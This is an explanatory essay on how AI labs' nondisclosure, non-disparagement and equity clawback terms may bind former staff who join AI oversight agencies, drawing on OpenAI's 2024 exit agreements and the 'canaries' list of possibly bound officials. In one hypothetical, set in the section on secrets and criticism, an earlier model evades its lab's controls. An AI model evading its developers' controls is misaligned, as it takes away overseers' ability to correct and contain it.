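# Nondisclosure, non-disparagement and equity clawback terms that bind former AI lab staff who become regulators

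## What a former lab employee may still owe, and what a regulator must be free to say

Companies that build advanced AI commonly ask staff to sign contracts that limit what they may say about the company, both during and after their employment. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) forbids a person to reveal specified information, whether or not it is flattering. A non-disparagement clause forbids critical or damaging statements about the company, even when they rest on public facts. Many employees also receive a large part of their pay in shares, and some companies have kept the power to cancel those shares or block their sale after the employee leaves. These terms cause a particular problem when a former employee joins an oversight agency, a public body that evaluates, inspects or regulates AI developers, because the new job consists largely of judging companies, possibly including the old employer.

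NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American agency's official page, lists among the agency's tasks voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests of models for national security risks. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It took its present name after President Trump ordered federal departments in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The UK AI Security Institute is a British government research body that tests advanced models, often before their release. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's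 rules for general-purpose models. Only the EU office has enforcement powers, so the American and British staff are "regulators" only in a loose sense, but officials at all three bodies have to reach conclusions that a developer may dislike.

Karen Dwyer, an invented recruit, spent four years training large models at a private AI lab in San Francisco and left with equity worth about $2 million at the lab's latest valuation. On her last day she signed an exit agreement. Three months later an oversight agency hired her to lead its tests of new models, and the first model to arrive came from her old lab. Her team found that the model helps with computer intrusions far more readily than a reader of the lab's published safety report would expect. Dwyer now has to tell her superiors, sign a public report and perhaps answer questions from legislators.

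One recent case came close to this. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the American centre, then chose Chris Fall instead before Burns had finished joining, according to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

### What Dwyer owes the lab

Dwyer's duty of confidentiality probably dates from her first day, since technical staff usually sign an NDA on joining. It covers what she learned at work, including training methods, unreleased products, internal test results and how the lab guards its systems. The duty continues after she leaves, for a set number of years under some contracts and indefinitely under others, and the law protects a trade secret for as long as it stays secret. If she breaks the duty, the lab can ask a court to stop her and award damages. Lawyers quoted in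 Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies are turning to trade-secret suits against competitors and former employees because they have little other legal protection for their technology.

The exit agreement added to this. Its core was a general release, in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer, but the lab had added other duties. One was a secrecy-of-terms clause, which forbids the signer to reveal what the agreement says or that it exists. Dwyer's lab is invented, but OpenAI's exit agreement had such a clause. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who revealed that agreement in 2024, reported that a former employee would violate it merely by acknowledging the NDA.

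Another was the non-disparagement clause, to which truth is no defence. A company that sues for defamation will generally lose if the statement was accurate, but Dwyer has promised not to criticise, and accurate criticism still breaks that promise. OpenAI's version lasted for life and made the signer liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", wording reproduced in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. According to the post, that wording sets no limit on liability, so one critical essay could in principle cost its writer more than they own.

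Some labs ask for the promise when they hire staff. Many staff at Google DeepMind in London signed a non-disparagement clause as a condition of employment, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, which draws on *Washington Post* reporting. The clause is also lifelong, and Google says it will ease the terms for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Google also says it does not apply the restriction to former employees, but researchers still want the old contracts changed, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Such an assurance is worth something to someone in Dwyer's position, but a company can change a practice it has only described. A waiver is stronger because it is the former employer's binding statement that it gives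 up its rights under a clause.

Equity is a different sort of tie, because owning shares does not in itself restrict what Dwyer may say. A lab typically grants shares, or share-like units, that vest, meaning that employees earn them by staying for a set time. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in 2026 over AI safety, two months before any of his equity vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing left to gain from a higher valuation. Dwyer stayed long enough to have $2 million in equity at stake.

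The lab may be able to keep that money from Dwyer in two ways. It may hold a right of clawback, which lets it cancel or take back equity or pay that an employee has already earned. Or it may let her keep the equity but prevent her from selling it. Shares in a private company have no open market, so staff and former staff often have to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company arranges. If the company decides who may take part, it can exclude Dwyer and leave her unable to sell her $2 million in equity.

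This lets the lab punish criticism without going to court, where it would have to prove a breach and face publicity. If Dwyer receives no invitation to sell, she cannot easily tell whether the omission is a threat or an oversight. Even if the lab would never retaliate, she has a conflict of interest, because a damaging finding may lower the value of her holding. This financial tie lasts until she divests by selling, giving away or surrendering the holding. Divesting would not release her from the promises in the exit agreement.

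### What the agency needs from her

Official speech is what a regulator says or writes as part of the job. In Dwyer's case it starts with internal advice, such as a memo urging the agency to press the lab for changes before release. A published evaluation may follow. She may also have to testify before a legislature or a court, or help prepare an enforcement referral, which is a file sent to a body that can penalise the company. She will also make many informal comments to colleagues or to reporters asking what a finding means, and some of these are borderline official speech or not official at all. She has to declare her own interests to the agency before doing any of this.

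The table takes the terms she signed at their literal wording and leaves aside whether a court would enforce them.

| Official act | Confidentiality | Non-disparagement | Cancellable or unsellable equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring her own interests | Yes, if there is a secrecy-of-terms clause | No | Only if the declaration itself breaks the agreement |
| Internal advice | Where it draws on what she learned at the lab | Possibly; colleagues are third parties | Little fear of reprisal unless the memo leaks, but her stake remains |
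| Published evaluation | Where inside knowledge shaped the tests or the text | Yes, if the findings are bad | Yes; the lab will read it and see her name |
| Testimony | Where questions turn to her years at the lab | Yes, if her answers are critical | Yes |
| Enforcement referral | Where the evidence comes from her old job | Yes; it accuses the company of wrongdoing | Yes; a penalty may also cut the value of her shares |
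| Informal comment | Where it draws on what she learned at the lab | Yes, if critical | Yes for the press, much less for colleagues |

Much of the non-disparagement column depends on how the clause is drafted. OpenAI's clause covered disparaging statements "to any third party", which on its face includes a colleague at the agency. But it applied only to statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and a confidential memo about test results hardly fits that description. A public report is harder to classify, because Dwyer's purpose would be to inform, but she would know that the report would harm the lab's reputation.

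In the discussion under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who had signed one of the agreements, argued that people in senior policy or testing roles already avoid disparaging companies so as not to look partisan. Hilton said it would be surprising if they felt constrained in their official duties, but made an exception for roles that involve unofficial public commentary about labs. Another participant replied that the wording was so broad that a signer could reasonably fear that being first author of an evaluation "especially critical of OpenAI versus its competitors" might count as disparagement.

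Hilton is surely right about tone, since regulators do not write polemics. But a sober evaluation can still do damage, because it attaches a result to a named company's product. NIST has published assessments of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in this form. If Dwyer's report states that her old lab's model assists intruders, that statement will harm the lab even if the language is moderate.

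It is less certain how much such clauses change behaviour. Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had signed OpenAI's agreement. Barnes wrote in the same discussion that fear of financial penalties had never affected a decision, and that the clause had not seemed to cover reasonable, factual criticism. Barnes thought signing probably still had some effect, through a wish to be known as someone who keeps agreements, so that labs would go on sharing confidential information. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests a pressure that would affect a conscientious official more than a careless one, even if no court would uphold the clause. A DeepMind employee quoted by Wilkins took a harsher view of the London contracts, saying that even if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people".

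### Protecting secrets and forbidding criticism

Labs still have legitimate reasons to require confidentiality. US law treats information as a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lab's training methods can qualify. Details of how it protects its models from theft should also stay secret because an attacker could use them. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*, reported that OpenAI alleges a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched the device to Apple, the kind of conduct these rules exist to prevent. Agencies also benefit from respecting confidentiality. The American centre depends on voluntary agreements, and developers would share less with it if they expected former lab employees on its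 staff to reveal what they knew.

A duty of confidentiality can be distinguished from a duty not to criticise by asking whether the lab would still object if the statement were flattering. If Dwyer tells a rival about a secret training method, the lab loses the secret even if she praises the method, and an NDA forbids the disclosure. If she writes, from public documents alone, that the lab's safety report is thin, she discloses no secret, and the lab would not have objected had she called the report thorough. Only a non-disparagement clause forbids that comment.

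Barnes made the same distinction, pointing out that an NDA already covers criticism based on what a person observed inside a company, so a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information. That is true for an ordinary former employee, but a regulator also knows what the agency finds out for itself. Dwyer's result about computer intrusions came from tests her team ran after she left the lab. Her old NDA doesn't cover that result, although the agency may have its own confidentiality agreement with the lab. Read literally, her non-disparagement clause does cover it, and so restricts the work the agency hired her to do.

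The line is harder to draw when a secret would also embarrass the lab. Suppose Dwyer remembers an incident, never made public, in which an earlier model evaded the lab's controls. The record may contain technical detail that a rival could use, but the public and the agency also have good reason to know about the incident. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) observed that for now the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A broad NDA helps them keep that control, and Barnes ranked confidentiality agreements among the biggest forces holding back criticism of labs on safety. Barnes wanted clear protection for employees who report safety concerns, even when the report discloses confidential information. Removing the non-disparagement clause would free Dwyer to publish her test results but not to discuss the old incident. The agency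 has to ask for each freedom separately, and it can reasonably offer the lab assurances about technical detail in return for letting her discuss the incident.

### Reading an official's silence

When a well-informed official examines a company and reports nothing wrong, people are usually somewhat reassured, because they assume the official would have spoken up. Suppose, for illustration, that observers think there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and that an official who is free to speak would report such a flaw 80% of the time. If the official reports nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 17%. But if observers also think there is a 50% chance that a contract keeps the official quiet whatever the tests reveal, the same silence lowers it only to 37.5%.

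Dwyer need not actually have held anything back for this to happen. It is enough that observers cannot rule it out, and a secrecy-of-terms clause stops her from helping them. Waiting for evidence of a distorted judgement does not help much either, because an official who complies with such a clause leaves no trace except an absence of criticism. Praise remains permitted, so the statements that do appear will lean in the lab's favour. Outsiders were puzzling over gaps of this kind in June 2024, when a group of former OpenAI staff and others went public with complaints about the company, restrictive non-disparagement agreements among them. The headline in one technology newsletter was Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

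Contracts are only one possible cause of an official's silence. By November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the American centre had stopped publishing its research and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office. Critics feared that findings might be altered or muted in deference to the industry. Someone who notices that Dwyer's report never appeared would have to consider political pressure, ordinary caution and the possibility that the model passed. An undisclosed promise to the lab would be another possible explanation, and nobody outside could check it.

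Officials who never signed a non-disparagement agreement can also be suspected of being bound by one. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed former OpenAI staff then working at NIST and at the American and British institutes as people who might have signed. Geoffrey Irving, research director at the British institute, was on that list until he reported that he had never signed the agreement.

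## The OpenAI exit agreements disclosed in 2024

Most of what outsiders know about the wording of such contracts comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 17 May 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) reported that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company or give up equity they had already earned. Five days later, a second Vox article reproduced letters, contracts and emails. OpenAI apologised and told most of its former staff that it was giving up its rights, so the case is also a rare example of how a company carries out a waiver and what that waiver can leave unsettled.

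### How a routine release became a promise of silence

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which are share-like interests in a holding company. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set the rules for these units. Unless the company agreed otherwise, a quarter of a grant vested after one year and the rest in monthly instalments over the next three years.

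The same agreement gave a departing member 60 days to sign "a general release of claims" against the company and its other members. Anyone who missed the deadline lost all their units, including vested ones. The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so staff had in effect agreed to sign a document that OpenAI would write later. Such releases are common, and a recruit who read the provision had no particular reason to expect more than the usual surrender of legal claims.

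OpenAI arguably could not put whatever it liked into that document, because a release of claims settles past disputes and a promise of future silence is a different kind of obligation. Perhaps a departing employee could have met the requirement with a bare release drafted by their own lawyer, though OpenAI could have answered that such a release was not "acceptable". The agreement excluded a few rights from the release, including indemnification and claims about later events, but the freedom to criticise was not among them.

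Departing employees had little time to understand the terms. The separation letter from OpenAI (2024) repeated the 60-day rule, but the General Release became void unless the employee signed within seven days. Vox found the seven-day limit in two cases. When one employee asked for another week to review the documents, a company representative replied that the release required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was warned that failing to sign "could impact your equity". In return for signing, the employee got only the right to keep units that had already vested. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

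Most people signed. After one man refused the first version and hired a lawyer, OpenAI's later papers replaced the threat to cancel his units with a warning that he would not be eligible for future tender offers unless he signed. The holding-company agreement allowed this, because it let the manager, an OpenAI company, decide who could take part in a tender offer, how much they could sell and at what price. Members also needed consent to transfer their units privately. OpenAI could therefore make a person's equity unsellable and still truthfully say that it had never cancelled anyone's vested units.

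The agreement gave the company two more powers over equity. The first let it remove a member who had given it cause, or whose continued membership it judged "materially adverse" to its interests, and then cancel all of that member's units. This is somewhat narrower than Vox's description, which had the power reaching any employee the company dismissed. It is also hard to apply to someone who has already resigned, because the separation letter classed leavers as withdrawn from the day they left. The second power, which was better suited to former staff, let the company buy out a withdrawn member at any time, "in its sole and absolute discretion", for the fair market value of the holding. A buyout is milder than cancellation, but it would deprive a critic of any later rise in value.

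### What a critical evaluation would have triggered

If Dwyer had signed this release and then published her finding about computer intrusions, the non-disparagement clause would have been the obvious problem. It protected OpenAI and its officers, employees, affiliates and equity holders. Read literally, it could cover a harsh report on another developer's model if that developer owned part of OpenAI.

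The clause had an exception for complying with the law or with a valid order from a court or "an authorized government agency". Compelled testimony would qualify, as long as Dwyer said no more than the order required. A report that her agency chose to publish would not obviously qualify. The agency might formally order her to write it, but OpenAI could dispute whether an employer's instruction to its own staff counts as an order. The exception also required the signer to promptly notify OpenAI's human resources department in writing of any such order, so the company might learn of a critical report before it appeared.

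Under another, more promising exception, the release did not prevent the employee from giving information to, or "fully participating in", an investigation before any state or federal agency. The drafters presumably had complainants and witnesses in mind, but the phrase is broad enough for an American official to rely on it. However, a voluntary test of a new model may not count as an "investigation". The exception would help British and EU officials less, because neither the UK AI Security Institute nor the EU AI Office is a state or federal agency in the American sense. The paragraph on arbitration mentioned "any government agency" without that limit, but only to make clear that agreeing to arbitrate did not stop anyone from communicating with one. Employees who signed the release also gave up claims for whistleblowing and retaliation. Later in 2024, OpenAI insiders took their objections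 to the company's agreements to the American securities regulator.

The confidentiality clause could affect an evaluation that contained no secrets. It barred former employees from using, as well as disclosing, information that included trade secrets, computer programs, strategies, staffing, practices and even "philosophies". If Dwyer chose a test because she remembered a weakness in the lab's training methods, she would arguably be using proprietary information, even if her report never mentioned the weakness. A test that any competent outsider would have run should be safe, but it could be difficult to show afterwards that a test met that description, so an agency would do well to record why it chose each one.

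The secrecy-of-terms clause allowed the signer to discuss the agreement with an attorney, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, and made the signer liable if any of them revealed the terms. The list did not include a new employer. Dwyer could disclose only what the law required, so answering a compulsory form would be safer for her than answering a hiring manager's informal question.

If OpenAI established a breach, it could seek an injunction, damages and its legal costs. It could also recover any "payments" made under the release, which defined the term to include equity. Former staff who refused to sign faced losing their units after 60 days, but even those who signed could lose them for a breach many years later. Disputes went to arbitration in San Francisco under California law, although either side could ask a court for an injunction. Arbitration hearings are usually private,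 so the company could have pursued a critic with less publicity than a lawsuit would bring.

### The dispute over "interference"

A separate dispute concerned the sentence just before the non-disparagement promise, in which the employee agreed not to "interfere with OpenAI's relationship" with current or prospective employees, founders, portfolio companies, suppliers, vendors or investors. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* interpreted this as forbidding any action that might damage the company's finances. When challenged, its authors explained that "interference" in contracts typically means anything that disrupts, damages or impairs a business, and that they had assumed the sentence covered effects on OpenAI's valuation.

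If they were right, the sentence was worse for a regulator than the non-disparagement clause, because an official could breach it without criticising anyone. Recommending that large models be licensed, or delaying a release for more testing, might unsettle investors.

Jacob Hilton, who still had a financial interest in OpenAI, asked which part of the text supported such a reading. He thought the sentence was meant only to stop people from taking OpenAI's business relationships for themselves, for example by hiring away former colleagues. On 1 June 2024 the writers added a note to their post setting out his view. They said they were not lawyers and were not confident that Hilton was wrong.

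The wording of the sentence about interference favours Hilton's reading. It lists relationships, not revenue or valuation, and it omits customers, whose departure would hurt a business most directly. Elsewhere, the release refers to the employee's "non-solicitation" obligations, meaning promises not to lure away staff or business contacts, but no clause has that name. OpenAI probably meant the sentence about interference, though it may have meant the older confidentiality agreement it attached as an exhibit. However, the list includes investors, and one could withdraw if a government found that a model was dangerous. A cautious official would have wanted OpenAI to waive this sentence explicitly.

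OpenAI's later emails did not do that, at least in the versions that former staff quoted. One version released people from "non-disparagement and non-solicitation" provisions. On Hilton's reading, that release probably covers interference as well, but on the broader reading, a separate duty not to interfere might have survived.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's replies

Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, left without signing the exit agreement. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence, AI that is generally at least as capable as people. Piper reported, without giving a figure, that he had publicly confirmed having to surrender what would probably have turned out to be a huge sum. Gadgetblog's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* described a departing employee, probably Kokotajlo,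 who gave up equity worth several times their family's net worth by refusing to sign.

Because he had refused to sign, he could describe the choice, which those who had signed could not do without breaching the secrecy clause. He could also criticise OpenAI, and he joined the group that went public in June 2024. In remarks to the *New York Times* that Platformer reproduced, he accused the company of "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence first.

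OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. Asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." OpenAI's denial appears to conflict with Kokotajlo's account, though both may be true. Under the holding-company agreement, equity was cancelled automatically when the 60 days ran out. OpenAI may have chosen not to apply its own rule, or Kokotajlo may have treated his equity as lost before the deadline. In either case, people had signed because they believed the threat.

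On 18 May Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said the company had never used it, and wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took the blame for how long it had lasted.

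The signatures on the documents complicated these accounts. Altman had signed the holding-company agreement in April 2023. His name appears three times on the signature page, once for the manager and twice on behalf of the members, for whom an OpenAI company acted as attorney. Kwon's name appears, as general counsel, on the separation letter requiring departing staff to sign a release or lose their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, was the company's signatory on the release. When Vox asked how the clauses had got into the holding-company papers without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologised for the distress but did not directly answer.

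Altman's account is possible, because an executive can sign an agreement of more than 50 pages without reading every provision. Kwon's is harder to accept as a complete explanation, because the separation letter is little more than a page long and the requirement in it is plain. An agency doesn't need to decide who knew what. If senior executives can be mistaken about their own standard contracts, the agency needs to read what former staff signed rather than rely on an executive's assurance that they are free to speak.

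### What the release emails did

On 22 May OpenAI announced that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also said it was releasing former employees from existing clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning OpenAI had made the same promise in return. The next day it told former staff, in a message seen by Bloomberg (2024), that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed the agreement.

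The emails differed on the duty of silence. In the discussion under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one participant quoted an email in which OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". A person who had worked there in 2017 received one in which OpenAI wrote that it "is releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision".

The first wording covers the whole agreement, including the secrecy-of-terms clause, but only reports an intention. In the second, OpenAI waives its rights, but only under two provisions. The former employee from 2017 noticed that the email had lifted the ban on criticism but not the duty to keep the agreement secret, so even announcing the release seemed improper. This person said nothing publicly until the human resources department gave permission on request. An official in the same position would have been free to criticise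 OpenAI but unable to tell an employer or the public that a restriction had existed.

OpenAI told Beth Barnes of METR in an informal email that it would release her from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation provisions of the general release, and that it "does not intend to enforce" similar provisions in other documents. Barnes thought the email's legal status was unclear because the general release could be modified only in a writing signed by both parties.

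That requirement may matter less than it first appears. The release required both signatures for an amendment, but the next sentence, on waivers, set no such condition. It added only that a waiver of one provision did not extend to others unless the waiver expressly said so. A company that gives up its own right is arguably waiving a provision, not amending the contract. California law, which governed the release, also allows a written release to end an obligation even if the other side gives nothing new in return. On this view, the email with the words "is releasing you" has a good chance of being legally effective if its sender had authority to bind the company.

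An email that states only an intention not to enforce the terms gives weaker protection. Someone who relied on it to criticise OpenAI could argue that letting the company sue over those remarks would be unfair, and an arbitrator might well agree. It is less clear that the email would protect remarks made after OpenAI announced a change of mind. That is a serious weakness for a regulator, whose work goes on for years, and a short letter signed by both parties would have removed most of the doubt.

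The exclusion for mutual agreements applied to some of the most senior former staff. Piper, who joined the discussion, identified the former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever as one and thought Anthropic's leaders, several of whom had come from OpenAI, were probably others. Hilton guessed that the exception covered only the people who originally left for Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other senior people. The number may be small, but people of that rank are plausible candidates to lead an oversight agency. A mutual promise is also harder to undo, since a company that releases a former executive will usually want to be released in return.

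Before 2019, OpenAI was a nonprofit, and the 2017 employee had no equity to lose but had still signed a non-disparagement agreement. According to Piper, people who had signed before 2019 did not reliably receive an email, though all those she knew of who wrote to human resources obtained a release. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received one.

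The post was less certain. It estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, some of whom had since moved into government, and at the time only five had publicly reported being released. Piper had stronger evidence than that count suggests. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the emails went out, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them, as did many others. Hilton suggested that people had stayed quiet publicly because they wanted to avoid a controversy, were still deciding what to say, or had no wish to criticise the company anyway. Some may also have felt bound by the secrecy clause, like the employee from 2017. So the waiver was probably widespread, but outsiders could not confirm that it covered a particular official who stayed quiet.

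### Equity and exit terms since 2024

CNBC (2024) reported in June that OpenAI had also changed its rules for tender offers, which neither the apology nor the emails had addressed. In at least two earlier offers, former employees could sell at most $2 million of equity each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Former employees also typically had to wait months longer to sell. The new policy set the same limit for both groups and stopped excluding former employees who worked for competitors. That exclusion is difficult to reconcile with a spokesperson's statement to Vox in May that former employees had been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked.

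| Power over a former employee's equity | OpenAI's later position |
|---|---|
| Cancel vested units if the person does not sign a release | It has not done so and will not (Bloomberg) |
| Recover equity after proving a breach of the release | It "never will take away vested equity" (Vox), though the release emails left the confidentiality duty in place for some |
| Buy the person out at fair market value | It will not enforce the provision and will revise the documents (CNBC) |
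| Exclude the person from tender offers | Former staff take part with the same sales limit, but current staff come first if there are too few buyers (CNBC) |

Piper had called on OpenAI to promise not to exclude anyone from a sale for refusing to sign a document or criticising the company. The June policy largely meets that request because it puts all former employees in one category. But it is only a policy, announced in a document on OpenAI's equity software.

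Later sales suggest that the change was genuine. Fortune (2024) reported that in December 2024 about 400 current and former employees who had received their stock more than two years earlier could sell to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 a share. Negi's *OpenAI Tender Offer Explained* reports that in October 2025 more than 600 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock, with a limit of $30 million each. These totals show that OpenAI generally let former staff take part, but not whether it excluded a particular critic.

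OpenAI reorganised its corporate structure in October 2025, so the 2023 holding-company agreement may no longer govern current holdings, but some of its controls continue in another form. A notice on OpenAI's website in 2026 warns that nobody may transfer or pledge its equity, directly or indirectly, without the company's written consent, and that a violation may lead to "the invalidation of the underlying equity". The notice's stated target is unauthorised trading, not criticism, but a former employee who tries to sell privately in order to take a government job could lose the holding. Donation is another way to divest. OpenAI has agreed to let current and former staff give eligible shares to charity, according to FeedBagel's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*.

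In December 2025 OpenAI abolished the rule that new employees wait a year before any equity vests (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*), so more people who leave will have equity to dispose of. Geoffrey Irving of the British institute left OpenAI before completing his first year and so never had vested equity there. Someone who left that early under the new rule would own some.

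A stock market listing would weaken OpenAI's hold over former staff more than any of these promises, because former staff could sell their shares on the open market once any initial restrictions ended. The company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but had not decided on the timing, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026).

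OpenAI's main public commitment on exit agreements is still its May 2024 promise to drop non-disparagement clauses from the standard papers. The promise did not cover confidentiality or terms that OpenAI negotiates individually with senior leavers. OpenAI has also kept private arbitration since the reforms. An agreement for job applicants on its website in 2026 sends most disputes over employment and its termination to arbitration, including claims for breach of contract, so a dispute over an exit term might never reach a public court. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, reported in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, reopened the separate question of how freely current staff can speak.

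## Finding out what a recruit has signed

A hiring manager can ask Karen Dwyer whether she may criticise her old lab, but if she signed a secrecy-of-terms clause, an honest answer may breach it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes an excerpt from OpenAI's clause, which bound the signer "now and forever" and barred telling anyone "directly or indirectly". Refusing to answer could also reveal the secret, because a manager who hears that Dwyer would rather not discuss her exit papers will guess why. The law may protect a recruit who answers anyway, but few recruits will know that at a first interview, and a nervous one may say there is nothing to declare.

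### An attempt to find out from outside

The canaries post tried to get round this problem in 2024 without asking anyone to break a promise. Its spreadsheet listed former OpenAI staff and the status of each. The names came partly from AI Watch, a website that tracks people who work on AI safety. The post assumed that most people who had left since 2017 had signed, given how much equity was often at stake. Anyone on the list who was free of the terms could have their entry updated by saying so in a comment or an email.

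The idea came from warrant canaries. Some companies state on their websites that they have never received a secret government order for client data. If a company later receives one, it deletes the sentence, and readers can infer that an order arrived. The version for former employees needed no statement in advance. If two former colleagues report that OpenAI has released them from their agreements and a third does not, people may start to suspect that the third is still bound.

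By the post's count, over 500 people might have signed, but only five had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them.

The list singled out five people whose jobs involved AI policy or testing. Three worked for governments: Bilva Chandra, a senior AI policy adviser at NIST; Paul Christiano, head of safety at what was then the US AI Safety Institute; and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the British institute. The other two were Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The original version had four more names, but Geoffrey Irving of the British institute, Chris Painter of METR and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service then said they had never signed, and Beth Barnes of METR said she had recently been released.

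The post named nine people at one time or another, and at least three of them had never signed. That is a high error rate for a list that could damage reputations, although the writers corrected it openly and had claimed only that these people might be bound. They inferred that possibility from each person's job history and had no evidence that a clause had influenced anyone's work.

Kelsey Piper thought OpenAI had by then released nearly everyone who signed. When a participant asked about the policy officials on the list, she guessed that OpenAI had released all of them, if they had ever signed. She took Irving's case as some evidence that the company had not always required the agreement. The participant was still surprised that people in such jobs had not cleared the matter up themselves, since an active non-disparagement duty seemed "clearly disqualifying" for most of them.

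Their silence was weak evidence, however, because so many people who were free also kept quiet. Suppose 500 people signed and OpenAI freed 475 of them. If only five of those 475 announced it, 25 of the 495 silent people would still be bound, which is about 5%, the same proportion as before anyone spoke. If 425 announced it, 25 of the 75 silent people would be bound, or a third. An agency is much better placed than the post's writers were, because it can ask every recruit and insist on a reply.

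A signed denial is not conclusive either, because a company could in principle draft an agreement that requires the signer to deny having signed it. One commenter pointed out that warrant canaries rely on limits to a government's power to compel speech, especially lies, and that those limits may not apply to private contracts. A court might well refuse to enforce a required denial, and it is hard to imagine a lab suing someone for failing to lie, but an agency has reason to check the papers as well as the denial.

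### Whether a hidden promise compromises an official

Much of the discussion under the post was instead about whether officials who had signed could be trusted. Jacob Hilton had argued that such jobs don't involve disparaging companies. He added that several of these roles required people to give up or donate their lab equity anyway, and that OpenAI would have looked extremely bad if it had enforced one of the agreements. He therefore thought the clause's effect depended mainly on how constrained each signer felt. Some may have felt quite constrained, while others may not have noticed the clause when they signed.

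His critics thought the signers' feelings were irrelevant. One was most concerned about people who had signed and taken policy or leadership positions without disclosing it, and called these "real breaches of trust". Another argued that readers can allow for an official's OpenAI equity if they know about it, but that the conflict is worse if the official has also promised the company silence to keep the equity, and the secrecy clause prevents readers from learning about that promise. On this view, outsiders would be unwise to believe an official who swore that the promise had never affected their work, even if it were true.

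Another participant thought this unfair to individuals, because many signers had probably forgotten the clause or were prepared to ignore it. In this participant's view, a charge of serious breach of trust needed evidence that the clause had affected what someone decided or said. A critic asked how anyone could ever get such evidence. One suggestion was to look for an official who was trusted to judge OpenAI, made a bland statement about it, and later turned out to have known something bad. The non-disparagement promise, rather than ordinary confidentiality, would also have to be the likely reason the official withheld it.

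That test is fair to the official, but outsiders could almost never apply it, because a satisfied evaluator would also write a bland statement and usually only the official knows the motive. The critics are therefore right that an agency should treat an undisclosed promise as a problem in itself. This does not mean that anyone on the list behaved badly. Anyone who had signed would have risked breaching a contract by disclosing it, and the standard government forms did not ask them to disclose it. The participant who defended them sensibly proposed that people taking independent leadership positions should state clearly that they have no conflicts of interest, "including legal obligations", backed by a consistent policy on divestment.

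### The papers differ from lab to lab

An agency that knew only OpenAI's exit agreement would ask the wrong questions of recruits from other labs.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a 2024 forum statement that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, and also in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, so someone who resigned might never have seen such an agreement. One person who left Anthropic in 2023 reported being offered no such agreement. The company had been removing the terms from its standard documents since 1 June 2024.

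Some of these agreements were also secret. The statement at first acknowledged only that some had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. A former employee replied that their own agreement had explicitly forbidden them from discussing its existence or terms. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, and that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so, even if the agreement had required secrecy.

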